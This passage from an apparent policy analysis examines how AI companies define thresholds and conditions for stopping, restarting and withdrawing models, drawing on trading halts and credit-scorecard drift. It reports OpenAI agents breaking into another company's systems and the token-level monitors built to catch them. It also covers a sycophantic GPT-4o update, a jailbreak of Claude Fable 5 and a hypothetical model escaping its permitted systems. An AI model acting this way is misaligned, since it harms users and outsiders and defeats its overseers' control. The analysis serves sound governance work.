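To rule out that a model needs a given level of protection, a developer has to define that level clearly. Anthropic announced that it had "ruled out" that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next level of protection. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by then, including the warning signs to test for. Anthropic replied that its policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy no longer contained the detailed warning-sign tests, so outsiders had less to check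 Anthropic's claim against.

METR held Anthropic to the cautious standard when it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, which had concluded that the risk from automated AI research was very low. In its May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion, though it did not claim that the risk was high. The staff survey behind the conclusion was small, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research well before it could automate all of it. Much of the evidence was not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Six months later, this kind of acceleration became the main question about one of Anthropic's thresholds.

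### Anthropic's twofold yardstick

Anthropic counts acceleration as dangerous when AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. Models could help build better models, which would then help even more, until dangerous abilities arrive faster than people can prepare for them.

Anthropic reported no such doubling in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026. It judged the model's effect on the pace of its research to be "in line with current trends" and said that outside testing by METR was consistent with this. Three weeks later, in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic raised its estimate of the speed-up to 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7.

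METR published its own estimate on 5 November, after working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Its researchers had access to test results for unreleased models, records of computing and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. They measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this estimate was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased models.

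Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, tried to find out how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. His best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, was that Anthropic's contains more coding and more tasks in which the model works independently. Those skills matter most for speeding up AI research, but they may also be the ones improving fastest.

Faster progress does not prove that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI had earlier found faster progress on three of four capability measures, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably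 played a large part in late 2025.

Staff reports did little to settle the cause. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents typically reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures, and METR suspected this was because they had in mind past studies in which people overestimated such gains.

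Counting code isn't much better. In July, METR (2026) examined what an eightfold rise in code output would imply about researchers' productivity. That rise could come from a huge speed-up in writing code that adds little value, or from a smaller speed-up in writing code that adds a lot.

If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, it was responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. On its own, it would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25, which is still within METR's interval. Treating that interval loosely as a spread of probabilities gives these results:

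| Reading of the yardstick | Best estimate | Chance that it has reached 2 | "Stop if shown dangerous" | "Stop unless danger is ruled out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total pace of progress | 1.9 | About 40% | Does not fire | Fires |
| Pace due to AI alone | 1.7 | About 20% | Does not fire | Fires |

The table probably makes the evidence look tidier than it is. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and its team disagreed about how to interpret the data. The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that progress on messier work may therefore have been slower. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

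METR might equally have underestimated the acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of its summary on uncutnews.ch, includes METR's warnings that some growth rates had recently risen further and that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. He promised an analysis of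 where Anthropic stood against its policy.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not cross it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argued that the company could not be confident of that given METR's findings. He acknowledged that METR's estimate applied to a newer internal model, Model 4, but thought Mythos 5.2 and Model 4 were reasonably close in ability.

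Anthropic's decision is defensible if someone has to prove that AI has doubled the pace, but much harder to defend if Anthropic has to rule that out, as it tried to do for biological weapons with Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic applies the test only to models it releases, the trigger can also miss acceleration caused by a stronger model that only its staff use.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. He called the delay a proactive step.

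This measure also leaves little room for a safety margin. If a sustained doubling is the dangerous level, the trigger should be set lower, perhaps at 1.5 times. Requiring the doubling to be sustained adds delay, because it takes months of data to show that a change has lasted. METR took 11 weeks to compare a year of progress with earlier years. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

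Acceleration affects every other threshold too. Suppose a company set its alarm at 40 hours when the time horizon was doubling every four months, and growth then became 1.9 times as fast. The horizon would grow 3.7-fold during the same four-month gap instead of doubling, so the alarm would have to drop to 21 hours, or to 28 or 11 hours at the ends of METR's interval. If the company's policy included the formula rather than only "40 hours", the company could keep the same protection by updating the growth rate, without amending the policy.

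## Writing the stop and the restart condition

A company that has chosen a measure and a threshold still has to write down what happens when a reading crosses the threshold. The rule has to cover what stops and what may continue, who stops it and how fast, what to do about an unclear reading, who may override the stop, and what ends it. US stock exchanges have a rule that covers nearly all of this in a few lines.

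### Trading halts

The exchanges halt trading in every share if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below its previous day's close. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, using its CSI 300 index.

| Part of the rule | United States | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Rise or fall in the CSI 300 since the previous close |
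| First level | 7%: trading stops for 15 minutes | 5%: trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Second level | 13%: trading stops for another 15 minutes | 7%: trading stops for the day |
| Third level | 20%: trading stops for the day | None |
| Late in the day | From 3:25 pm, only the 20% level applies | From 2:45 pm, a 5% move ends trading for the day |

Nobody has to judge whether the fall is justified, and no company can ask to exempt its own shares. The halt gives traders time to find out what happened and decide what they are willing to pay.

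Trading can resume before the index recovers. The index will probably still be about 7 percent down, so the market would immediately stop again if the first level still applied. The exchanges therefore use each of the two lower levels only once a day, and the next halt comes at 13 percent. A rule for AI needs a similar provision, because a model that has passed a capability threshold will still be above it when work resumes.

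China's rule lasted four trading days. On 4 January, the first day, the CSI 300 fell 5 percent in the early afternoon, which halted trading for 15 minutes. Within a few minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7 percent and the exchanges closed for the day. On 7 January the index reached both levels within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

The regulator partly blamed a "magnet effect", in which a known threshold pulls the price towards it. Suppose a fund has to raise cash today, the index is down 4.5 percent, and trading will stop at 5 percent. If the fund waits, it may be unable to sell, so it sells now. Other funds do the same, and their combined sales push the index over the threshold. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows in theory that traders who fear a halt bring their orders forward, which can make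 prices swing more and make the halt more likely.

The speed of the fall from 5 to 7 percent in China fits that account. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The index fell about 5 percent again on 11 January, when traders no longer had a halt to fear.

The US rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and the index did not fall as far as 13 percent on any of those days. A group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though its members had designed or worked with the rule. The four halts are also a weak test of the magnet effect, because on three of the days the index was down 7 percent within about five minutes of the opening, which left traders little time to rush to sell before the halt.

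The evidence for a magnet effect is suggestive, and it is strongest where the trigger levels are close together. China left only 2 percentage points between the level that triggered a short pause and the level that closed the market, while the US has 6 between its first two levels.

An AI company could similarly rush a release to get ahead of a test. If a test is due on 1 March and a bad result would block a release, managers have a reason to release in February. The rule can remove that reason by barring releases from the date a test is due until its result is in. It can also set a lower threshold for a mild first response than for a full stop. If a model's time horizon doubles every four months, it would reach thresholds of 20 and 40 hours about four months apart.

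### How precise AI companies' promises are

Few AI companies have written anything as definite as the exchanges' rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) compares twelve companies' policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each policy on 65 weighted criteria and gives a quotation and a reason for every score.

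Their standard for a halt clause starts with two thresholds. One is for risk, such as a score on a dangerous-capability test, and the other is for the safeguards that must be in place once the model reaches the risk threshold. The company should commit to pausing development or deployment if it can't bring its safeguards up to the required level. The pause lasts until it can, so the clause also sets the restart condition.

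Stelling and colleagues place this commitment under risk analysis and evaluation, one of four groups of criteria:

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score from combining the companies' best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows the scores of an imaginary company that matched the best score on each criterion. Even that company would get 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest figure of the four. That group also covers how much risk a company will accept, so these scores are only a rough guide to halt clauses. Across all 65 criteria, Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

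The wording on pauses was particularly weak. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. If exchanges had a rule that they "may consider halting trading, as appropriate", traders couldn't plan around it and nobody could show that the exchanges had broken it.

The scores measure written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But their findings show why counting halt clauses overstates how much companies have promised. In one of the seven policies in which METR counted conditions for halting development, Meta promised that it "will stop development" if a model reached a critical level of risk that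 could not be mitigated. That is firmer than "may consider", but it leaves the decision to stop with whoever judges whether the risk can be mitigated.

A vague promise to stop depends more on the person who made it than a specific one does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would find out in time. The promise specifies an action but no proxy or threshold, so it can't take effect until Amodei changes his mind.

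The law may even discourage companies from writing precise stop conditions. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company can avoid giving prosecutors something to check by promising to "consider" stopping rather than promising to stop within 24 hours of a certain test score.

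### Who decides, and who may override

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards for OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The people responsible for the company's revenue can therefore overrule the group unless the board steps in.

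Banning overrides completely would be unwise, because a rule's writers can't foresee everything. A stop might, for example, cut off a hospital that relies on the model. But the rule can make an override harder than a stop. One security officer could be enough to stop work, while an override might need a board vote, written reasons and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, a single vote could cancel the trigger for good. The board should not be able to change the threshold by the same vote, or it could avoid ever recording an override.

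### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI wrote a much more exact stop in August 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems. It applies to individual pieces of internal work, such as a training run, and deals with what a model is doing at the time. In the monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. These search the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

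OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a timetable for alerts and pauses. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

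An unclear reading therefore leads to a stop, as it does under the cautious rule for thresholds. To illustrate the downside, suppose the system sends 100 of these urgent alerts in a month, 5 of them genuine, and staff can settle 80 percent of the genuine alerts and 80 percent of the false ones within half an hour.

| Rule | Genuine alerts that lead to a pause | False alarms that lead to a pause |
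|---|---|---|
| Pause unless staff show that the alert is false | 5 of 5 | 19 of 95 |
| Pause only if staff show that the alert is genuine | 4 of 5 | 0 of 95 |

OpenAI's version catches one more real violation but adds 19 needless pauses. That is probably worthwhile when each pause holds up one piece of work for a few hours. It would be much harder to defend if each alert stopped the whole company, so a strict default works best when the stop is narrow.

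The rule covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. On 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

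Even if everyone meets the timetable, the pause can come an hour after the system notices the activity, which may be long after the activity began. OpenAI "aims" to send the alert in time, and staff are "expected" to pause, so neither step is automatic. The research team, whose work the pause would interrupt, is one of the three teams that judge whether the alarm is false. An automatic pause that staff could lift would avoid both problems, but with these figures it would interrupt all 95 harmless activities instead of 19.

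### A stop that needs no reading

Anthropic has adopted a stop that doesn't depend on any test of danger. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace of development.

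Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the wait would apply to models much more capable than their predecessors and that a qualified agency could extend it. Safety work would be exempt. Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments and said the company might lengthen its wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He thinks even a short wait keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

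A fixed wait avoids most of the problems with thresholds. Nobody has to decide what level is dangerous or how to count cheating, and a weak test can't prevent the stop. The restart condition is equally simple, since the wait ends on a known date. But unless someone has the power to extend the wait, it ends on that date regardless of what the company has learned about the model by then.

The wait also costs less time than its length suggests, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, then:

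delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do 60 days of work. With a model that made them 1.2 times as fast, they would have done that work in 50 days, so the wait delays them by 10 days.

| How much faster research would go with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
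| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

These delays recur with each new model. They also grow with the hazard, because the more a model would speed up research, the more waiting for it sets research back. This happens whether or not the company measures the speed-up.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait before using each new model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had written in his first essay on pacing that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If the forecasting model is roughly right, the proposed wait falls well short of that, but nobody can yet check this kind of forecast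 against experience.

Someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier and which projects count as safety work. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. That decision is hard because teaching a model to find software flaws, for example, helps a security team but may also make the model a better programmer and so speed up development of the next model. A rule could require the company to list its exempt projects before the wait begins and let an outside evaluator remove projects from the list.

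### Why restarting is harder to specify

One bad event is enough to justify a stop, but a restart needs evidence that such events have become rare. Suppose a company stops because a model broke out of its permitted systems during a test run, and decides to resume once this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. To show that with 95 percent confidence, it needs about 3,000 consecutive runs without a breakout. If one breakout occurs, it needs about 4,700 runs in total. The runs must also resemble the work the company wants to resume closely enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

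A restart condition can't rely on time alone. A trading halt can end after 15 minutes because traders use the time to collect information, but a paused model is as capable after six weeks as it was before. Only the safeguards can improve, so the restart condition has to measure them instead of repeating the measurement that triggered the pause. If the company retrains the model to remove the fault, the result is a new model, and test results from the original may no longer apply.

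OpenAI set two restart conditions for its August pause, only one of which people could check. The company had stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the paused projects one at a time, and each had to meet new security requirements before resuming. For example, breaking into one part of the system could not by itself open a way to the internet, which engineers can test by attacking the system. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning to "establish more evidence of alignment", but it did not say how much evidence would be enough or what test would supply it.

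Anthropic's delay to pretraining its next model also lacks a specified condition for resuming. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic alone decides when the work is ready, and that nobody outside the company saw the original date. OpenAI's perplexity proposal likewise did not specify its milestone for resuming.

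Companies tend to report how much work they did during a stop, which is easier to measure than the remaining danger. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Very few issues might remain, or the systems might have had so many that thousands are still unfixed.

If two teams search independently, their results can be used to estimate how many flaws remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 200 serious flaws and the other finds 150, with 120 on both lists. The second team found 120 of the first team's 200, or 60 percent. If it found the same share of all the flaws, there are about 250 in total (150 ÷ 0.6). Together the teams have found 230, so about 20 remain. The true number is probably higher, since both teams will tend to find the easy ones. Still, a restart condition could sensibly set a limit on this estimate, but not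 on a count of repairs.

Restarting in stages reduces the damage if the restart condition was too weak. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. A company could then restart its smaller training runs and leave the largest until last, so that any remaining fault shows up where it does less harm. But each stage needs its own condition, or managers under pressure will treat the first approval as permission for all the later stages.

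### A model clause

The following clause is an invented example with placeholder figures. It uses a time horizon of 16 hours because METR considers measurements above that unreliable. Some of the most capable models would already trigger it.

*Every 60 days, an outside tester measures the 50 percent time horizon of our most capable model, including any model that only our staff use, and counts cheating as success. We release no new model between the date a test falls due and the date of its result. If the upper end of the tester's 95 percent range reaches 16 hours, or if the tester has no reliable result within 14 days of the due date, our head of security stops all training of that model and its successors, and all staff use of it, within 24 hours. Existing customers keep the models they already have. Security repairs and the tests in this clause may continue on isolated computers, under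 a list of projects that the tester has approved. Only the board may override the stop, by a two-thirds vote with published reasons. An override lapses after 30 days, and the board may not renew it or change this clause while a stop is in force. Work resumes one project at a time, smallest first, when two independent teams estimate that fewer than five serious security flaws remain, and the model has completed 3,000 consecutive realistic test runs without leaving its permitted systems. The tester confirms both results before each project resumes. Before the first one does, the board and the tester publish the level at which the next stop will occur. If we don't meet these conditions, the stop continues.*

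## Retiring or withdrawing a model already in use

The model clause above lets existing customers keep their models. AI companies withdraw models often, sometimes several times a year, but almost always to save money or computing power and rarely because of a hazard. The retirement schedules of OpenAI and Anthropic contain no numerical threshold at which a hazard would require withdrawal.

### Retirement by calendar

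Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates and promises customers at least 60 days' notice. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones and says it has usually announced a model's retirement about a year after release.

These dates are the earliest on which Anthropic may retire a model, unlike an engine disc's life limit, which the FAA sets as the latest point at which an airline must remove the disc. For Anthropic's newest models, the earliest retirement date is in November 2027. In mid-November 2026, one older model was still available a month after its earliest retirement date, and no rule required Anthropic to remove it.

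OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three for specialised versions, but previews sometimes get only two weeks. It may give less notice if "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". This exception is the only provision in either schedule for a hazardous model, and it specifies no measure or threshold. It lets OpenAI retire a model faster once it has decided to, but doesn't oblige it to retire one. OpenAI usually retires models for commercial reasons. An email to developers, posted as *Deprecation notice*, mentions reliability and a simpler choice of models, and OpenAI removed o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT because few people used them.

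Some customers can keep using a model after its retirement date. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep running it, and Amazon and Google set their own dates for the versions of Claude they operate. Continued use does little harm when a model is retired to free up chips, but a withdrawal for safety would have to cover those customers too. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

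### The population stability index

Banks have long had a numeric trigger for replacing a model. They use statistical models called scorecards to estimate the chance that a customer will default, which usually means missing three payments within 12 months. Checking these estimates against actual defaults is slow. If a bank takes on 100 customers with an average risk of 5 percent, it has to wait a year to see whether about five of them default (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). Meanwhile, it can check whether its customers still resemble the ones whose records it used to build the model.

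The bank sorts customers into bins, for instance by credit score, and compares each bin's share of customers now (actual) with its share when the bank built the model (expected):

population stability index = sum over all bins of (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues report that the earliest reference they found is a 1994 textbook by E. M. Lewis, which also supplied the customary thresholds. The bank does nothing below 0.1, investigates from 0.1 to 0.25, and may need to rebuild the model above 0.25.

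Suppose a bank expected 20 percent of its customers in each of five bins:

| Bin | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.135 |

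At 0.135, the bank should watch the model but need not replace it.

The index measures how much the mix of customers has changed, but not whether the customers have become riskier. Say the model predicts default rates of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 percent for the five bins, an average of 5 percent. With the new shares, the predicted average falls to 4 percent. If the shares had moved the other way, with 30 percent of customers in the riskiest bin and 10 percent in the safest, the average would have risen to 6 percent and the index would still be 0.135.

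More seriously, the index can miss growing errors when the model's inputs stay the same. If rising interest rates make customers in every bin twice as likely to default, the bank loses twice as many loans as the model predicted. But each bin still holds 20 percent of customers, so the index stays at zero and the bank finds out only when the defaults arrive.

The index can also rise for a harmless reason. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender looks up everybody's records for a marketing campaign, every potential customer gains an enquiry without becoming riskier.

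### How reliable the customary levels are

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million sets of customers for each of several cases, and counted how often the index reached 0.25:

| Customers | Bins | Index reaches 0.25 when nothing has changed | Index reaches 0.25 after a moderate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2.3% | 25% |
| 50 | 10 | 24% | 55% |
| 500 | 5 | Practically never | 0.01% |
| 500 | 10 | Practically never | 0.03% |

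The false alarms come from chance. Even when nothing has changed, the index averages roughly (bins − 1) ÷ customers. With 10 bins and 50 customers, that average is 0.18, which is high enough for a typical reading to put the bank on watch.

Potgieter and colleagues also criticise the index for missing moderate changes in large samples. But their moderate change has a true value of 0.1, so a rule that triggers at 0.25 should not respond to it. A weakness of the rule is that 0.25 doesn't correspond to any particular size of loss. Chance can also decide the result near the threshold, even with 10,000 customers. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), a change designed to score about 0.25 scored below that level in 27.5 percent of simulated data sets.

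Potgieter and colleagues propose a different statistic, whose thresholds depend on the number of customers and bins. With 10,000 customers in 20 bins, a bank using their settings would need a new model once the count in each bin of 500 had shifted by roughly 31 customers. That may be too sensitive, since du Pisanie and colleagues warn that standard statistical tests react to trivial changes in large samples, such as a rise in the share of men from 50 to 50.5 percent among 100,000 customers. They also describe a measure, proposed earlier by two of them, in which the bank permits less change when it would lose more from a faulty scorecard. A trigger for a hazard also needs a threshold tied to the possible harm.

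An AI developer could calculate the stability index for the kinds of request its model receives. Suppose personal advice rises from 5 to 15 percent of conversations and everything else shrinks in proportion. The index is then about 0.12, enough to prompt a closer look. OpenAI might have found this useful in 2025, when it acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. But the index would not have detected the fault that led to this admission, because it tracks requests and the fault came from a change OpenAI had made to the model.

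### The flattering GPT-4o update

That fault led to one of the few withdrawals that companies have described in detail. Each of the removals below went ahead without a published threshold:

| What customers lost | Who decided | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI | It flattered users and encouraged harmful impulses |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 replaced it |
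| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | Few people still chose it |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US government, through an order to Anthropic | Researchers had found a way round its safeguards |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the April update. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user. After the update, ChatGPT flattered people more, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

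Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to choose between good test results and a few testers' unease. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

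A stricter threshold on user approval would not have helped, because people tend to like a model that flatters them, so the flattery raised the score. OpenAI could have caught the problem with an "or" rule that let the testers' doubts alone delay the release. It had made only five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year, so a few extra days of testing for each would have been a small burden.

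OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could move quickly because it still had an earlier version that did the same job, so customers did not have to rebuild anything or find another supplier.

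OpenAI then promised to block a launch if "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" pointed to problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. It did not say which measurements it would use or how many testers would have to object.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that losing GPT-4o was the biggest complaint when OpenAI's team took questions on Reddit. By 11 August the company had restored GPT-4o for paying users, as Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

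Altman said OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep its older models, according to Roth's *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5*, but he gave no level of usage that would lead to a model's removal. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, VentureBeat reported. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February, but that business customers could keep using it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

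By then, only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o each day, according to a company figure in eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If the figure includes free users, who had not regained access in August, it understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it.

OpenAI could have published a usage trigger in August, for example to retire GPT-4o once the share of users choosing it had stayed below 0.5 percent for 90 days. Users would then have known what to expect. But retiring a model for low usage is a way to save money, and a usage trigger would keep a dangerous model available as long as enough people used it.

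Some people did consider GPT-4o dangerous. VentureBeat reports that one critic, Terre, thought its flattery and tendency to reinforce delusions made it fundamentally unsafe. He saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of the harm, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. If he is right, the users most affected are also the most likely to demand an override, and a company that relies on their subscriptions will find it hard to refuse.

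OpenAI's conduct fits a commercial motive better. It still offers GPT-4o to developers, who build it into their own products, and plans to stop on 14 January 2027, 11 months after removing it from ChatGPT. It gave those developers three months' notice, although it generally promises six.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to the company statement quoted by Willison (2026).

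Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. As a result, an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. To withdraw a model from only some of its users, a company must already have a reliable way to identify them.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders could repeat the comparison because most of the models it named were already available to customers.

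Like the later Fable 5.1, Fable 5 had filters with a wide safety margin. In Anthropic's view, the jailbreak got through only this margin and did not reach the abilities the filters were meant to protect. The government stopped the model anyway. Stopping it was defensible as a first response, since a breach of the margin may be the first sign of something worse, and officials could not yet know how far the technique would go. An 18-day stop with no stated test for ending it is harder to justify.

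The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported the 99 percent figure as a result and did not mention any rate it had been required to reach before restarting the model.

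According to Anthropic, governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

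On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. The last score can change suddenly, when somebody posts online a technique that only one team knew. A trigger based on the total could therefore fire too late for a powerful jailbreak that is still secret. It would be safer if a high score on the first two criteria were enough to fire the trigger.

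The draft does not yet contain any levels. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start "deploying preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not promise to withdraw the model.

### Keeping retired models

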